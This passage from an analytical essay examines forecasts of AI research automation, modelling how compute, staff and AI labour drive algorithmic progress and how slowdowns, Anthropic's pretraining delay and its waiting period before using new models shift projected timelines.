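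Models differ most in how they represent AI's contribution to research effort. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that two earlier models split research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute is needed to go from AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks to AI that can do all of them. AI contributes more as the simulation moves through that gap.

The last step is easy to get wrong because the parameters depend on one another. Suppose efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while compute grew 3.3-fold and staff doubled. A compute weight of 0.20 implies a return to research, r, of 1.16, and a weight of 0.59 implies an r of 0.93. Both pairs predict 2.5-fold annual growth in efficiency if compute and staff keep growing at the same rates. If compute growth halves, the first pair predicts 2.2-fold annual growth in the long run and the second predicts 1.8-fold.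 A forecaster who draws the weight and r independently will include many combinations that are inconsistent with past growth.

Even a careful calculation can produce a very wide range of forecasts. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035 in most simulations. The range for research output is much narrower, from 300-fold to 3,000-fold.

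### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast. The compute weight α is 0.45, and λ and φ are both 0.5, so r is 1. Compute grows 3.3-fold a year and staff doubles. The logarithm of effort therefore grows by 0.45 × 1.19 + 0.55 × 0.69 = 0.92 a year, so effort grows 2.5-fold. The example starts on a balanced growth path, where efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year because r is 1.

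In the second case, compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, while staff keeps doubling annually. In the third case, staff growth halves in the same way, from 2-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

| | Steady growth | Compute growth halved | Both halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effort | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in efficiency, year 1 | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
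| Growth in efficiency, year 2 | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Growth in efficiency, year 5 | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Total gain in efficiency after five years | 99-fold | 46-fold | 28-fold |
| The same gain if growth adjusted at once | 99-fold | 26-fold | 10-fold |
| Total gain in effective compute | 39,000-fold | 900-fold | 560-fold |

When growth in both inputs slows, efficiency growth takes about 1.8 years to fall halfway to its new long-run rate, and a fifth of the gap remains after five years. A forecaster who applied the rule g_A = r·g_R immediately would predict a 10-fold gain instead of 28-fold.

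The last row falls much further because it includes training compute, which has no such delay. Halving compute growth cuts the five-year gain in effective compute by a factor of about 43. Smaller training runs account for a factor of 20, and slower algorithmic progress for 2.2. If the best algorithms yield their gains only at large scale, as the experiments with Transformers suggest, the loss from algorithms would be larger and come sooner.

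### The same case with complements

In this example, a slowdown in chips reduces forecast growth less if compute and researchers are complements than it does under Cobb-Douglas. With σ at 0.5, efficiency rises 74-fold in five years when inputs grow steadily and 45-fold when compute growth halves. Under Cobb-Douglas, it rises 99-fold and 46-fold. With steady growth, compute grows faster than staff, so researchers become the scarce input and much of the extra compute adds little. Slower compute growth mostly removes compute that would have added little anyway.

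The result reverses if AI supplies the labour. If compute growth halves but effective research labour grows tenfold a year, research effort grows about 2,150-fold over five years under Cobb-Douglas, but only 44-fold when σ is 0.5.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the evidence from Anthropic already rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra labour roughly doubled the pace of progress, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. His first point depends on experimental compute having stayed near its trend. With σ at 0.5 and the example's other values, unlimited labour on fixed compute could make algorithms improve at most 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress, overall progress would be at most about 1.3 times as fast. If Anthropic also doubled its experimental compute, these limits rise to 2.1 and 1.7, and 1.7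 is close to the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. So if Tadepalli is right about the extra compute, it is harder to rule out that labour and compute are strong complements.

### Slower compute growth and METR's time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a simpler version of the procedure. They assume that the time horizon is a power of effective compute, that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate. Growth in algorithms is then r times growth in compute, and

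growth in time horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth in compute

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Both ε and r are constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

An appendix adds human researchers, whose number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent. Staff makes so little difference because training compute raises capability directly, whoever does the research. (The appendix gives researchers a weight of 0.67, although Ho and Whitfill had put compute's weight at about two thirds. At 3.3-fold compute growth, swapping the weights only moves the result between about 42 and 46 percent.)

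Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the adjustment period, which they say has a half-life on the order of months. That is true only if φ is close to 0. The half-life is ln 2 / ((1−φ) · g_A), so with their 3.5-fold growth in efficiency it is about 7 months at φ = 0 and 13 months at φ = 0.5. If growth halves, the half-life doubles, to more than two years at φ = 0.5. Their forecasts are probably too pessimistic about the first years of a slowdown.

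They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls after the slowdown. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish, in which case a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

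Progress has since been faster than the trend in that comparison. The paper used a seven-month doubling time, but the April revision by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. This is little evidence for or against the main claim, because compute growth hasn't slowed yet.

### What could slow the inputs

Extrapolating recent growth rates soon gives absurdly large quantities. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, after growing 3.2-fold in a year. Four more years at that rate would take them to about 200 gigawatts, around two fifths of average American electricity use. New power plants and grid connections take years to build, so the sites that companies are building now largely determine how much power they can use in the next year or two. A forecast can use the capacity of those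 sites for that period and needs a growth assumption only for later years.

Chip supply also limits how fast a laboratory's compute can grow. New AI computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025. If world capacity and OpenAI's compute keep growing at these rates, OpenAI's share of running chips, which was 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, would pass 100 percent in the fourth year. With the lower estimate of 3.2-fold growth for OpenAI, that would take roughly eight to nine years. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than world capacity only while the laboratory can take share from other users. American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese laboratories can buy, so forecasts for those companies need a separate compute projection.

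A similar limit applies within a company. According to Epoch AI, laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two years before they reached the limits of their infrastructure.

Money may limit compute growth before electricity does. Anthropic's compute spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate of growth would bring it to more than $2.5 trillion, roughly a twelfth of today's American economy. If revenue grows more slowly than that, the company has to borrow or sell shares, and compute growth depends on what lenders and investors expect from AI.

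The price of renting chips also matters. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. He thinks that if models became as good as human remote workers, competition could push the rent towards a typical white-collar wage, about $50 an hour. A fixed budget would then rent only a twenty-fifth as many chips.

The supply of skilled researchers has had less attention. Doubling staff every year for five years means hiring 31 new researchers for each one employed today, while American universities award only a few thousand doctorates in computer science a year. Companies can recruit from other fields and train people themselves, but headcount would then grow faster than skill. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow.

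Epoch AI was more optimistic in a report for Google DeepMind on the period to 2030. It examined compute, power and data for training and judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck. This supports using continued growth in training compute as one scenario. The report doesn't cover hiring, and a forecaster should still run a case in which two or more inputs slow down together, since an investment slump would cut spending on both chips and salaries.

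### A six-week delay

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model to estimate the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

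The estimate is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms, and the delayed run can use those improvements.

Even a complete halt to research can cause a lasting delay shorter than the halt itself. In the worked example, suppose that all research stops for six weeks while the laboratory keeps adding chips and staff. Efficiency is six weeks behind schedule when work resumes, but only about 17 days behind two years later, because the larger research effort of later years makes up most of the delay. If hiring and chip deliveries also stopped, the full six-week delay would remain.

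Slowing the loop through AI labour has a larger effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent.

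### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. One question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The experts' median probability was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

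When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. They therefore seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good, and much less about what would follow. These medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

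The threshold is very high. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. Applying Anthropic's measured speed-up to the same baseline gives about 80-fold a year. The two years would also have to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029, so progress would have to speed up again almost immediately. The events of 2026 make 8 percent look low, but the outcome is still uncertain.

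### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In April, the group's leading forecasters moved their median dates for fully automated coding more than a year earlier. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one.

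The choice of that threshold is a weak point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on coding uplift, and their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The group converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even under its most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large in November had a probability of less than 4 percent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had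 put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift reported by staff exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
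| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data and the METR report influenced the group more than any other source. The 1.7 is also disputable. It matches a doubled pace with 80 percent of the acceleration credited to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Using Tadepalli's 44 percent instead gives 1.36, which is more likely under the model.

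I would put the least weight on the February date. When a model assigns a probability below 4 percent to an event that then happens, the few simulations that predicted it may have done so for the wrong reasons, in which case the error carries over into their predictions for later years. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because growth from May to November was then less steep than in most of the other simulations.

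All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. This could mean that the group updates too cautiously, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. METR's deliberately conservative model from February has a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99 percent of AI research. Unlike the AI Futures Project's model, it leaves out superhuman research judgement, so much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from assumptions that can't be tested against the record of past inputs.

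### Cotra's extrapolation

On January 14, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026, and within weeks she thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative. In November, she wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which METR considered the most informative. She also says her estimate of a tenfold uplift is very uncertain and could be substantially too high or too low.

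The forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If staff and compute stay on their old trends, uplift must grow 5.3-fold a year, using the worked example's values, just to keep progress at a steady doubled pace. An uplift of 10 today would need to reach about 53 in a year, and more than that for progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April and about 12 by November, or growth of roughly 6.6-fold a year. Taken at face value, that is just enough to sustain the doubled pace. But the two figures come from informal reports about different models. If uplift really rose from 2 to 4 over the same period, it grew only 3.3-fold a year, and the faster pace would already be fading.
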